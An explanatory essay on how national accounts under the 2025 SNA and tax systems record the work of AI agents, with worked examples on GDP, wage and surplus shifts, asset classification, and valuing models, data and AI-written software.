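# Measuring the Output of AI Agents in National Accounts and Tax Systems

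## How national accounts and tax systems count work

National accounts are statistics that describe a country's economy as a connected set of money flows. They record what its firms, households and governments produce, who earns income from that production, and what they do with the income. Their best-known figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value that the country's producers add in a year or a quarter. Most countries follow one manual, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The United Nations' *The System of National Accounts (SNA)* page traces its origins to 1947. The current edition is the 2025 SNA. The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted its resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), without a vote on 10 June 2025. The United Nations says the new edition keeps the basic theory of the 2008 one and adds guidance on subjects such as digitalization. According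 to a United Nations guidance note from the revision, the 2008 text did not mention artificial intelligence.

Governments tax much of what national accounts measure, including wages, profits, spending and property. Finance ministries also rely on the accounts to forecast revenue. Both systems took shape when people did nearly all the work that required reading, writing or judgement.

AI agents now do some of that work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work with little human direction. For example, it might read a client's payslips, fill in a tax return, check the totals and correct its own mistakes. The deployer is the firm, household or government that uses the agent. The provider is the company that sells access to the agent or to the AI model it runs on.

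Providers usually charge by the token, the word fragment in which AI models read and write, and quote prices per million tokens. Producing those tokens depends on two activities, training and inference, which both use compute, the processing work that chips do. In training, engineers build a model by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the model until its output improves. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, which uses chips and electricity again for every job. How compute divides between the two is largely unknown outside the companies, so *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) had to rely on anecdotal evidence to assume a roughly equal split between inference on one side and training and research on the other.

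### Three ways to compute GDP

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up production, spending or income. The formulas below follow *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP.

The production approach starts from each producer's value added:

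Value added = output − intermediate inputs

An intermediate input is a good or service, such as an office's electricity, that a producer uses up in making something else. GDP is the total value added by all resident producers, plus taxes on products, minus subsidies on products.

The expenditure approach adds up what final buyers spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

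The income approach adds up what production pays out:

GDP = compensation of employees + operating surplus + taxes on production and imports − subsidies

Operating surplus is what remains of value added after the producer has paid its employees and its taxes on production. GDP is "gross" because it doesn't subtract depreciation, the wear and ageing of buildings, machines and software, so the surplus here is gross too. Highfill and colleagues split it into net operating surplus and consumption of fixed capital, an older name for depreciation. The 2025 SNA encourages countries to publish net figures alongside the gross ones because depreciation is a cost of production.

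In one of the paper's examples, the three approaches give the same total. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. Adding the two sales would give $125 and count the generator twice. Counting value added avoids this. The AI provider is assumed to buy no inputs, so it adds $25, and the software company adds $75, for a total of $100. On the expenditure side, the customer has invested $100 in software. On the income side, the two companies together pay employees $75 and keep $25 as surplus.

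Highfill and colleagues note that the $25 the software company paid for the AI generator does not measure how much the AI contributed to the program. If the generator made the programmers faster, the gain is part of the company's operating surplus, and statisticians cannot separate it from the rest. GDP therefore includes the gain but does not report it separately.

### Who counts as a producer

The draft chapters in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024) define production as an activity under the control and responsibility of an "institutional unit", which uses labour, capital, goods and services to make other goods and services. The unit must also own the resulting goods or be entitled to payment for the services. Fish farming therefore counts as production, but the unmanaged growth of fish stocks in international waters does not, even if the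 fish are valuable.

The United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, gives four attributes of an institutional unit. It can own assets in its own right, takes economic decisions for which it is legally accountable, can typically take on debts and enter into contracts, and has a complete set of accounts or could meaningfully have one. Only households and legal or social entities (companies, non-profit bodies and governments) qualify. When people share a home and a budget, the SNA treats the household as the unit, not each person.

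An AI agent does not meet these conditions, even when it makes decisions that a manager used to make. It has no assets of its own, and the law holds the people and companies behind it responsible when something goes wrong. The 2025 SNA treats AI as something that units own. The United Nations' *Digitalisation* chapter classes an AI system as a special type of software, while equipment with AI built into it is still classed as equipment.

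An agent earns no income in the accounts. The fee for its use is revenue for the provider, which uses it to pay suppliers and staff and keeps the rest. The deployer owns what the agent produces, and customers pay the deployer for it. Setting up a company for an agent to run would not change this. The company would be the institutional unit because the law recognises it, and any surplus would belong to the company, under the ultimate control of its shareholders.

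The SNA counts only part of what households produce for themselves. It includes the goods they make, the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves and the work of paid domestic staff, but excludes other services that household members perform for one another. It also has a separate category, mixed income, for the earnings of people who run unincorporated businesses, because their pay and profit arrive as one sum. If a self-employed tax preparer handed half the work to an AI agent, the accounts would show no shift from wages to profit because they record both as mixed income.

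Korinek and McKelvey think the exclusion of machines may become harder to sustain. They argue that national accounts assume an economy organised around people, and that the line between capital that a firm uses up and an agent that produces output may blur as AI systems grow more capable. They propose a measure called "AI GDP", which treats all AI activity as if it took place on an island that trades with the human economy. It would complement the standard accounts, which they accept handle AI adequately for today's purposes. The measure would group AI activity separately, but it would not assign wages to AI agents.

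### A firm replaces eight clerks

In this invented example, a tax-preparation firm sells $1,000,000 of services to households in a year. It buys $300,000 of domestic inputs, such as rent, electricity and ordinary software, and pays ten clerks a total of $400,000. That leaves an operating surplus of $300,000.

The firm then brings in AI agents. It keeps two clerks, who cost $80,000, and pays a provider $60,000 for the agents. Sales and other inputs stay the same. The provider and all its suppliers are domestic.

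| | Ten clerks | Two clerks and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to households | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Inputs other than agents | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Payment for agents | $0 | $60,000 |
| Firm's value added | $700,000 | $640,000 |
| Wages in the firm | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Operating surplus of the firm | $300,000 | $560,000 |
| Value added of the other suppliers | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Value added of the provider and its suppliers | $0 | $60,000 |
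| GDP from the activity | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

GDP from this activity does not move. The expenditure approach gives the quickest proof: households bought $1,000,000 of tax preparation before and they buy $1,000,000 of it now. The payment for agents is an intermediate input, so the $60,000 that disappears from the firm's value added turns up in the provider's and its suppliers'. (With a foreign provider the $60,000 would be an import, and GDP from the activity would fall by that amount.)

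Wages fall from 57 percent of the firm's value added to 12.5 percent. The firm saves $320,000 in pay and spends $60,000 of that on agents, so its surplus rises by $260,000. For the economy as a whole, the fall in wages depends on how much of the $60,000 becomes pay for people at the provider and its suppliers. Total wages would fall by $260,000 if all of it did and by $320,000 if none did. Whatever the share, total surplus rises by the same amount that total wages fall.

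The table leaves out what the eight clerks do next, taxes, and any response by competitors. If the clerks find other jobs, their new work adds to GDP elsewhere, and over a few years that could matter more than anything in the table. Highfill and colleagues similarly exclude changes in productivity and shifts in employment from their examples. The table shows only how statisticians record the substitution itself and does not forecast the effect of agents on GDP.

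### Value and volume

The table is in dollars of the day, which national accountants call values. A value is a price multiplied by a quantity, so it can change when either does. To see whether an economy is producing more, statisticians compute volumes, which strip out price changes. Reported economic growth is normally growth in the volume of GDP.

For a change between two periods, the relation is:

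Value index = price index × volume index

The SNA drafts from the UK Statistics Authority give an example in which prices rise by 5 percent and volume by 8 percent. The value index is 1.05 × 1.08 = 1.134, a rise of 13.4 percent. Statisticians mostly use this relation in reverse. They know from surveys and company records how much money changed hands, so they divide the value index by a price index to get the volume index. A price index used this way is called a deflator.

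Suppose the tax-preparation firm had earned its $1,000,000 from 5,000 returns at $200 each. With agents, it cuts the fee to $160, which attracts enough customers to raise the number of returns to 6,250. Sales are still $1,000,000, but the price index is now 0.80. Dividing the unchanged value by the index gives 1.00 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25, so the volume of tax preparation has risen by a quarter. If the lower fee had attracted no new customers, sales would have fallen to $800,000 and volume would have stayed at 5,000 returns. In the table above, the fee and the number of returns don't change, so value and volume give the same result.

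Real economies contain many products, and their quantities cannot simply be added together. Ten tonnes of coal plus twenty tonnes of sugar is not a meaningful total, and the drafts point out that the same is true of ten cars of one type plus twenty of another if they differ in quality. A volume index therefore averages the growth in each product's quantity, weighting each product by its share of total value, and statisticians should adjust the quantities for changes in quality. If the agents' returns contained fewer errors than the clerks' returns, the volume of output would be higher even at the same count. Similarly, a count of tokens alone does not measure the volume of AI services, because a million tokens from a weak model are hardly the same product as a million from a strong one.

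### Where the tax bases sit in the accounts

A tax base is the thing or amount that a government taxes. The main tax bases are wages, profits, consumption and property. Each has a counterpart in the national accounts, but the two seldom match exactly.

The income approach to GDP counts wages as part of compensation of employees. Income taxes on those wages come at a later stage. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 SNA describes how production generates income, which goes to those with a claim on it and which governments then redistribute through taxes, social contributions and benefits. GDP therefore has no separate item for a clerk's income tax, because it already includes the clerk's full pay before tax. What Americans call payroll taxes mostly finance social insurance, and statisticians record the employer's share as part of compensation. They classify a tax on a firm's wage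 bill or headcount as a tax on production if it isn't tied to social insurance.

Profits correspond roughly to operating surplus, which is what a firm has before it pays interest and, if the surplus is gross, before depreciation. Tax codes have their own rules for deducting both, so the $560,000 in the example is not the firm's taxable profit. Like income tax, a profit tax comes out of income that GDP already includes.

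Korinek and McKelvey call income and payroll taxes the backbone of revenue in advanced economies. If income moves from wages to surplus, a finance ministry can therefore collect a different amount of tax from the same $1,000,000 of GDP.

Value added tax (VAT) is the broadest tax on consumption, which is a component of GDP in the expenditure approach. Firms collect VAT in stages. At a hypothetical rate of 10 percent on top of the fee, the tax-preparation firm in its original form would charge households $100,000 of VAT, deduct the $30,000 it had paid on its own $300,000 of inputs, and send $70,000 to the government. Its suppliers would together have sent the other $30,000. The total is 10 percent of what households bought, before VAT, so the SNA records almost all VAT as a tax on final purchases, mainly those of households. Unlike income tax, VAT is a separate item in GDP. Statisticians add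 it, along with other taxes on products, to the sum of value added, so GDP from the activity would be $1,100,000, the amount the households paid.

Property is a stock rather than a flow, so its value appears in the balance sheets, which list what each sector of the economy owns and owes at the start and end of the year. The yearly tax on land or premises that a business uses is a tax on production, which the business pays out of value added before any surplus remains. An agent occupies no premises of its own, so this tax affects it only through the buildings that house the provider's chips.

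## Recording AI work in the accounts

When a firm uses an AI agent, statisticians have to record both the fee it pays the provider and what the agent produces. In the tax-preparation example, the fee is an intermediate input and the finished return is household consumption. Statisticians have to classify each one separately, but they can use the same procedure for both.

### Sorting a piece of AI work

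Start with whether anyone sold the work. If someone did, the treatment depends on the buyer.

A household's purchase is consumption even if the product lasts for years, because homes are almost the only things households buy for private use that count as investment. A foreign buyer's purchase is an export, however long the product lasts.

When a firm buys a product, statisticians also need to know how long it will last. Under the SNA, the purchase is investment if the firm will use the product in its own production for more than a year, and an intermediate input if the firm will use it up sooner. The same test applies to governments, but their short-lived purchases are inputs into public services. Most of these services have no market price, so statisticians value them at what they cost to provide. The fee for an agent in a tax office therefore counts toward GDP as part of government consumption.

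When work isn't sold, how statisticians record it depends only on how long it will be used. If a bank's agents write software that the bank will run for five years, statisticians record it as own-account production, as if the bank had sold the software to itself, and count it as investment. They usually have to value it by adding up its costs. If the same agents write a weekly sales summary, statisticians don't record it separately, because it is part of the bank's work for its customers.

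| AI work | How statisticians record it |
|---|---|
| A household subscribes to an AI assistant | Consumption |
| A law firm pays by the token for contract review | Intermediate input |
| A public hospital pays for a scheduling agent by the month | Input into public services, and through their cost government consumption |
| A retailer buys custom software to use for five years | Investment |
| A bank's agents write software that the bank will use for five years | Investment, from own-account production |
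| A bank's agents write internal weekly reports | No separate entry |
| A foreign firm pays a domestic provider for agents | Export |

These answers are the same when the seller is foreign, but statisticians then subtract the purchase as an import. The procedure works only when somebody pays or bears a cost, so AI services that are free to users need separate treatment.

### Three worked cases

Highfill and colleagues apply this logic to three cases using supply and use tables, which list who supplied each product and who bought it.

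In one case, a telecommunications company pays a computer systems design company $100 for a customer-service application that includes AI. The application will last, so the $100 counts as investment. The design company spends $20 on rent, electricity and similar inputs, which leaves it with $80 of value added. Its suppliers add the other $20.

The paper's text mistakenly gives the design industry's output as $120. In the accompanying table, $120 is the output of all industries together, and the design industry's own output is $100. Anyone who used the $120 figure would calculate $100 of value added for the design company and, after adding its suppliers' $20, a GDP of $120, even though the only final purchase was $100.

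In another case, the telecommunications company builds the application itself. It does $50 of research and development (R&D) on the AI and then writes $50 of software that uses it. Nobody buys either one, but statisticians record $100 of investment because both are lasting assets. All of it appears as the company's gross operating surplus. The company uses staff it already has, and the accounts already include their pay, so recording the assets adds $100 to output and nothing to costs.

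The remaining case is the previous section's software company, which used a $25 code generator to make a $100 program. The three sets of figures look like this:

| | Software made for sale | Research and software made in-house | Software made with a code generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate inputs | $20 | none | $25 |
| Value added of the software's maker | $80 | $100 | $75 |
| Value added of suppliers | $20 | none | $25 |
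| Compensation of employees | $60 | none added | $75 |
| Gross operating surplus | $40 | $100 | $25 |
| Investment | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| GDP | $100 | $100 | $100 |

GDP is $100 in each case, and the split between pay and surplus has little to do with AI. The difference in pay between the first two columns reflects only which costs were already in the accounts, so it doesn't mean that in-house development pays nobody.

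As the previous section noted, the $25 fee does not measure what the AI contributed. The company that used the generator pays its employees $55 and keeps a surplus of $20. If it would otherwise have paid them $80 to write the same program, the generator saved $25 in pay, which equals the fee, and the surplus would have been $20 anyway. If it would have paid them $95, the generator saved $40 in pay and raised the surplus by $15. The company reports the same figures in both cases, because its accounts do not show what it would have paid without the generator.

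We can infer from the fee only that the buyer expected the generator to be worth at least $25. To measure what it was actually worth, we would have to compare people who have it with people who don't. Highfill and colleagues cite one such experiment from 2023, in which software developers with an AI programmer finished a task 56 percent faster than a control group. Such results come from outside the accounts and measure time on one task, so someone still has to convert them into dollars.

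### Is AI an asset?

The United Nations draft treats AI as a "special type of software". This seems to conflict with the BEA paper by Highfill and colleagues, who "do not view AI itself as an asset type".

The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group* (2024) sets out the 2025 SNA's new list of assets, which renames "computer software" as "computer software, including artificial intelligence systems" (code AN.11531) and adds a line beneath it, "of which: artificial intelligence". This line is a subtotal. If a country invested $100 billion in software and $20 billion of that was AI, the line would show $20 billion and the total would stay at $100 billion. The draft chapter only encourages countries to report the line, so a country can adopt the 2025 SNA without publishing a figure for AI.

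The idea goes back to *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note from the revision by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts. The group accepted that the software class already covered AI, but it wanted a named line because AI might automate many service jobs and users of the accounts would need to see it. It also thought AI fitted badly into the SNA's definition of intellectual property products, the broader category that includes software. That definition describes knowledge that a developer can sell or use, whereas an AI system applies knowledge to carry out tasks. The group therefore proposed adding "artificial intelligence systems" to the definition.

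The BEA paper treats AI as a technology that appears in several kinds of asset, so AI doesn't need an asset type of its own. Research on algorithms is R&D, the machines that make advanced chips are equipment, and an application with AI in it is software. Firms invest in all of these, and American statisticians already count them as investment.

Neither position changes GDP. Under both, the $100 application is $100 of software investment, and the disagreement is about how much detail to publish. In the in-house case, a country that kept the paper's split and used the new SNA line would report the $50 of software as AI and leave the $50 of AI research under R&D, so the AI line would omit half of what the company spent on AI. This supports the BEA paper's point that AI doesn't fit into one class. It is a weak argument against publishing the line, though, because without it the $50 of software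 wouldn't be identified as AI either.

A more serious objection is that statisticians may be unable to fill in the line. When the United Nations consulted countries on the proposal, a majority accepted the definition of AI, but there was less agreement on the separate line. Several respondents said that AI was hard to separate from other software and databases in practice. According to the guidance note, however, businesses can be expected to identify their AI spending using criteria such as whether a program uses machine learning or needs human input. It is doubtful that many accounts departments could apply those criteria to a typical software invoice.

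The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* says that respondents in a later round of comments asked how a line for AI assets would help anyone analyse labour markets, which was one of the purposes the draft gave for it. The editors proposed rewriting the passage for clarity. The question is a good one, because a deployer that replaces clerks with agents normally buys a service and acquires no asset, so its spending would not appear in the AI line.

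The line will also take years to produce comparable figures. The IMF (2025) gives 2029–2030 as the recommended period for implementing the new standards. The OECD's *Investment*, a 2026 review of capital spending in mostly rich countries, notes that AI investment still has no standardised definition as a separate asset category. The OECD doesn't expect data on the new basis for enough countries until around 2030.

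### Where the sorting goes wrong

Bundling is probably the most common difficulty. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to its office suite and raises the price from $20 to $25 a month per user. A business customer reports $25 of spending on office software. The total is correct, but it doesn't identify any of the spending as AI. The extra $5 isn't a reliable measure of the assistant's value either, since the company might have raised the price anyway or might be giving the assistant away to keep customers.

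The same problem arises with physical products. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts gives the example of a farmer who buys an autonomous tractor. It considers it impractical to separate the AI from the machine, so the farmer has invested in a tractor. The tractor also needs weather and positioning data every day. The farmer uses up this data as it arrives, so a subscription to it is an intermediate input. If the farmer also pays a regular fee for the AI, statisticians have to decide whether that fee buys a service or a software licence.

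The choice between service and licence can change GDP. Under the 2008 SNA rule that the group quotes, a licence is an asset if the buyer expects to use it in production for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. Regular payments without a long-term contract are payments for a service. If the buyer makes a large payment at the start and smaller ones in later years, the first is investment and the rest are for services. The United Nations draft adds that, for practical reasons, one-year licences that renew automatically should also count as assets.

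The tax-preparation firm from the previous section pays $60,000 a year for its agents. Under a month-by-month contract, the fee is an intermediate input and GDP from the activity is $1,000,000. If the provider instead offers the same agents at the same price under a one-year licence that renews automatically, and statisticians treat the licence as software, the $60,000 becomes investment. The firm's value added then rises from $640,000 back to $700,000, and GDP from the activity rises to $1,060,000, even though the agents prepare the same returns.

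Net figures are less sensitive to this. If the licence runs from January to December, it loses all its value within the year, so depreciation is also $60,000 and the net total stays at $1,000,000. When software investment jumps but net domestic product doesn't, statisticians should check whether providers have changed their contracts. Another warning sign is a mismatch in the supply and use tables. If the provider reports $60,000 of service sales and the firm reports $60,000 of software investment, recorded supply will exceed use for services and fall short of it for software.

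Cloud contracts make both problems worse. Many firms get agents through a cloud company, which bills them together with data storage and rented servers. The United Nations draft describes cloud services as mainly intermediate inputs, which is the right default for agents billed by use. The draft distinguishes several kinds of cloud service, including access to bare hardware, access to finished applications and the automation of whole business processes. An agent that handles invoices could plausibly belong to either of the last two. A statistician who sees only the total on the bill can record the spending correctly but cannot tell how much of it went on AI.

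If a firm has a long-term cloud contract for its own dedicated server and bears the operating risk, the draft treats the firm as the server's economic owner and the contract as a way of financing the purchase, rather than as a contract for services. So a firm that runs an AI model on servers reserved in this way has invested in equipment, while a competitor that pays by the token for the same model has bought an intermediate input, even if their agents do identical work.

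The SNA's editors gave AI services little space. One respondent to the consultation pointed out that the section on AI did not mention or explain these services. The changes proposed in response included adding the words "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a sentence about cloud computing.

### What the codes separate

Statisticians sort transactions using industry codes, which classify producers by their main activity, and product codes, which classify what producers sell. Neither records how a firm does its work, so an insurer whose AI agents handle every claim has the same industry code as one whose employees do.

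The guidance note found no mention of AI in the fourth revision of the International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC) or version 2.1 of the Central Product Classification (CPC), the main international lists of industries and products. *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of AI in the national accounts* (Baer, 2022), a presentation for the IMF, reported that 42 of 48 respondents supported separate product classes for AI, but 40 opposed separate industry classes. The reasoning was that specialist firms did not do most AI development. Firms built AI for themselves or bought it from consultants and software publishers, so it looked more like a new type of product than a new industry. That argument was reasonable in September 2022. It is weaker now that several large companies mainly sell access to their own AI models, although plenty of AI development still happens elsewhere.

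Newer industry classifications mention AI but don't give it a separate category. In an appendix, Highfill and colleagues place AI software under computer programming, consultancy and related activities in ISIC's fifth revision. The 2022 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) lists AI research as an example of R&D in the physical, engineering and life sciences, code 541715. Companies can use the example to choose a code, but the published figure for 541715 still combines AI laboratories with companies that study batteries.

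The codes are much more detailed for machines than for services. The American product list has a line for non-military robotic vessels, and it separates industrial robots that lift and load from other industrial robots. The supply and use tables list three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have a single category for all engineering services. Sales of AI agents are also poorly covered. They are grouped with other software and computer services, where statisticians may also apply a price index that has little to do with the price of tokens.

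*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the American tables still had no product category for AI alone, and that new data collections would take many years to become usable. External data can help to isolate AI in a satellite account, but the main accounts will keep mixing it with other products.

The next edition of NAICS may not help much. Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) sets the release of the Canadian version for January 2027. The US government put its proposed changes out for comment in summer 2026. According to USWCC's *Take Action*, a campaign page for women-owned businesses, the proposal would merge 46 industries and split two, one covering streaming and social networks and the other covering rental of consumer goods. By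 that count, software publishers and AI providers would not get separate codes.

Even a new code would take years to reach the data. The US Census Bureau published its first figures under the 2022 codes in January 2024. It expects most of its programmes to switch by the end of 2027 and the last survey to follow in 2030.

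## Valuing models, data and AI-written software as assets

When a firm buys a program, statisticians can take its value from the invoice. Most AI models have no invoice, because providers keep them and sell access. Firms also keep most of the data they collect and much of the software they write. Statisticians value all these unsold assets by what they cost to make, a method called sum-of-costs valuation.

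### Adding up the costs

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, list the costs that go into the value of data: labour, intermediate inputs, depreciation of the equipment used and, for producers that sell their output, a mark-up for expected profit. The same list works for a model. If a provider trains one on its own chips, the sum might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Cost | Amount |
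|---|---|
| Pay of researchers and engineers | $200 million |
| Electricity, rented compute and other purchases | $250 million |
| Depreciation of the provider's own chips and buildings | $450 million |
| Return on the capital tied up | $100 million |
| Recorded value of the model | $1,000 million |

For chips, the total should include only their loss of value during training, because the accounts already record their purchase price as investment in equipment. The 2025 SNA also includes a return on capital when a government makes an asset for itself, and the IMF's *Consistency in the application of the sum of costs approach* proposes the same for government finance statistics.

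Guidance differs slightly on when to treat training data as a separate asset from the model. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, the draft on digitalisation, excludes the data's value from the model's because the data could have other uses. It makes an exception for a database that a firm builds solely to train one program and cannot reuse. A 2024 draft of the Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* makes no such exception in its summary. One country could therefore record such a training set, worth $100 million, as data while another records it as AI software, although total investment would be the same.

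Cost is a poor guide to what a model is worth. Valuing models at cost gives the same figure for one with millions of customers and one that hardly anybody uses, if both cost the same to train. In the OECD working paper *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) expect this method to give conservative figures for AI because it may miss part of the market value. They add that statisticians and academics still disagree about the size of the mark-up. Statisticians still use the method mainly because firms keep records of their costs.

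### How fast a model loses its value

To get from yearly investment to a capital stock, statisticians use the perpetual inventory method. It needs a series of past investment and an assumed rate of depreciation, with everything in the prices of one year:

Closing stock = opening stock + investment − depreciation

Suppose the $1 billion model goes into service on 1 January and loses value in equal yearly amounts. GDP rises by $1 billion in the first year whether the model lasts one year or three. The table shows the stock at the end of each year and net output, which is investment minus depreciation. It leaves out what customers pay to use the model.

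| | Stock, one-year life | Net output, one-year life | Stock, three-year life | Net output, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $0 | $0 | $667 million | +$667 million |
| Year 2 | $0 | $0 | $333 million | −$333 million |
| Year 3 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$333 million |

Strictly, a model that lasts no more than a year does not count as an asset under the SNA. The extra $1 billion of GDP then disappears as well, but net output is the same as in the one-year column.

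If the provider trained a $1 billion model every year, depreciation over a three-year life would equal investment by the third year, and the choice of service life would then affect only the capital stock. The choice affects net output when spending is growing. If spending is $1 billion, $2 billion and then $4 billion, a three-year life gives depreciation of $2.33 billion in the third year, so that year's investment adds $1.67 billion to net output. With a one-year life, it adds nothing.

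The United Nations draft suggests that a long life can suit AI software that learns while in use, since it may improve at almost no cost. That seems right for a fraud detector that improves with every case, but wrong for a large model that its provider trains once and then replaces, because a better model makes the old one obsolete even if it works as well as ever. Statisticians could check the life they assume against how long providers keep old models on sale. Difficulties like this are one reason GDP remains a gross figure. Another, according to the drafts from the UK Statistics Authority, is that users are accustomed to it.

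### What the United States plans for data

The 2008 SNA valued a firm's own database as an asset only at the cost of organising it, and treated the cost of producing the data inside as an expense. The 2025 SNA treats that cost as investment if the firm will use the data for more than a year. Arora (2026), the director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compares a manufacturer's sensor data to a farmer's tractor and says BEA plans to make the change in its 2028 revision of GDP.

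Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, sets out the proposed method, which starts from pay:

Investment in data = multiplier × sum over occupations of (employees × average pay × involvement rate)

The involvement rate is the share of an occupation's working time that goes into making data. BEA first picks occupations that plausibly produce data, using a government database of what each job involves. It then takes a sample of online job advertisements and calculates the share that list skills such as digitisation or database management. Skills in analysing data don't count, because analysis uses data rather than producing it. BEA rounds the rates to the nearest 5 percent, sets anything below 10 percent to zero and caps the rest at 90 percent.

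It also removes time that the accounts already treat as R&D or software. If the rate estimated from advertisements is 40 percent, and 20 percent of people in the occupation mainly do research, the adjusted rate is 40 × 0.8 = 32 percent. The published rates include 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 percent for database administrators, 30 percent for accountants and only 10 percent for software developers.

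Job advertisements are an unreliable basis for this. Coyle and Poquiz mention vacancies that ask for several programming skills when the job mostly involves spreadsheets. Existing estimates may also miss a lot of work. *Data Is Not Oil, Bacon, or Gold* (2023), an article from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites an estimate by Goodridge, Haskel and Edquist that official figures for in-house software and databases leave out 43 percent of the employment involved in making software and data.

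The multiplier covers everything other than labour. To calculate it, BEA divides total output by labour costs in two computing-service industries and averages the ratio over ten years. Because nobody sells the data, BEA builds a "pseudo-output" price index. It takes the growth in wages and other input costs and subtracts a five-year average of growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. The subtraction allows for efficiency gains among people who make data. The index rose by about a quarter between 1997 and 2024. BEA gives data an average life of five years, which is also the task team's default, and writes off a third of the remaining value each year.

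On these assumptions, American investment in data grew from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, when the stock of data was worth $1,966 billion. The same assumptions raise measured GDP growth for 2002–2024 from an average of 2.14 percent a year to 2.21 percent.

The effect on the level of GDP is larger. Private investment in data enters GDP in full, but government data adds only its depreciation, because the cost of government services already includes staff pay. In 2024, depreciation on all data equalled 2.54 percent of GDP with data counted as an asset. Private investment exceeds private depreciation while the stock is growing, so the change would raise GDP by somewhat more than 2.5 percent. The effect on net domestic product would be much smaller. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts expects the extra depreciation to offset most of the extra investment.

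Counting data as capital slightly lowers measured productivity growth in the U.S. The companion paper, *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner 2026), treats data as an output when firms make it and as an input when they use it. This raises the contribution of information technology capital to GDP growth by about a third, from 0.38 to 0.51 percentage points a year. It also adds more to capital input than to output, so some growth previously attributed to efficiency is now attributed to the use of data. As a result, total factor productivity (TFP) growth falls from 0.629 to 0.605 percent a year. (The paper's text gives the fall as 0.021 points and its table gives 0.024.)

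### Estimating AI investment from patents

BEA's method measures data but not how much of it is used for AI. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate AI investment directly. They multiply a country's total spending in a category, taken mostly from official statistics, by an "AI intensity coefficient". For computers, software and telecoms equipment, the coefficient is the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information and communications technology. If a country invests €10 billion in software and its coefficient is 20 percent, its estimated AI investment in software is €2 billion.

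Their total for the European Union in 2023 is €257 billion, within a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. This isn't investment as the national accounts define it. The largest part, €105 billion, is for skills, which covers the pay of AI specialists and university teachers as well as corporate training. R&D, data and equipment come to €129 billion, about half of the total.

The calculation assumes that firms buy AI in the same proportion as inventors patent it. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss faster adoption in some sectors. It also assigns no AI investment to countries without AI patents in the categories that use patents. The highest ratio is 1.33, which would mean that AI accounts for 133 percent of a country's spending on computers. The ratio can exceed 1 because the two patent counts use different definitions. An earlier estimate by the European Commission's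 research centre put AI investment in the EU at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020. AI spending surely grew over the next three years, but much of the difference between the two estimates must come from definitions and methods. Fonteneau and colleagues' estimates are useful for a rough comparison of large countries, but I would not put them into GDP.

### When agents write the software

A bank needs a new loan-processing system. A few years ago, five programmers would have taken a year to write it, at a full cost of $1,000,000. Now one programmer directs AI agents for a few weeks, and the full cost is $100,000, including the agents' fees. The system does the same job, but recorded investment is 90 percent lower.

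The lower dollar figure can be accurate, since a product can become cheaper without becoming less useful. The problem arises when statisticians convert the value into a volume. If their price index for in-house software also fell by 90 percent, they would divide $100,000 by 0.10 and get $1,000,000, so volume would be unchanged. An index like the one BEA proposes for data would fall far too little, because it follows wages and a five-year average of productivity in two whole industries. If the index stayed flat, the accounts would show the bank investing in a tenth as much software as before.

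Statisticians might also record the wrong cost. BEA also uses the sum of costs to value software that firms write for themselves, and a formula that starts from pay doesn't directly count what firms spend on agents. If the bank keeps all five programmers and they use agents to produce ten systems a year, their pay is the same, so the formula still gives roughly $1,000,000. With a multiplier like the one for data, the agents' fees would affect the estimate only as computing-service firms' own costs changed, and those changes would be averaged over ten years.

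Coyle and Poquiz think that near-zero production costs undermine cost-based valuation of AI-made works altogether. The alternatives have serious problems too.

To value the bank's system at its market price, statisticians would have to find a comparable one that is sold, because the bank doesn't sell its own. Coyle and Poquiz illustrate the difficulty with songs, where it is unclear what the unit is or whether an AI-generated song should have the same value as one by Taylor Swift. Even a good match might not change the answer much. If any software company can use the same agents, one that asks $1,000,000 for the system will lose the contract to one that asks $150,000.

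**Replacement cost** is what it would cost to build a system again today. For a new system, this is the same $100,000. A system that the bank wrote for $1,000,000 two years ago would also cost $100,000 to replace, so it would lose most of its recorded value while still in use. Statisticians could instead use what a human team would have charged. That would keep the older system's value at $1,000,000, but for the new system it would credit the bank with $900,000 of output that the bank neither paid for nor could sell.

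**Expected earnings** come closest to measuring usefulness. If the system saves the bank $400,000 a year for five years, the savings are worth about $1,520,000 today at a discount rate of 10 percent. If it lasts only three years, they are worth about $990,000. A guess about the system's life can thus change its value by about a third. The bank would also have to separate the savings due to the system from those due to the bank's staff and data. The 2025 SNA uses expected earnings to value some biological resources, such as forests, but timber has a market price on which to base the estimate.

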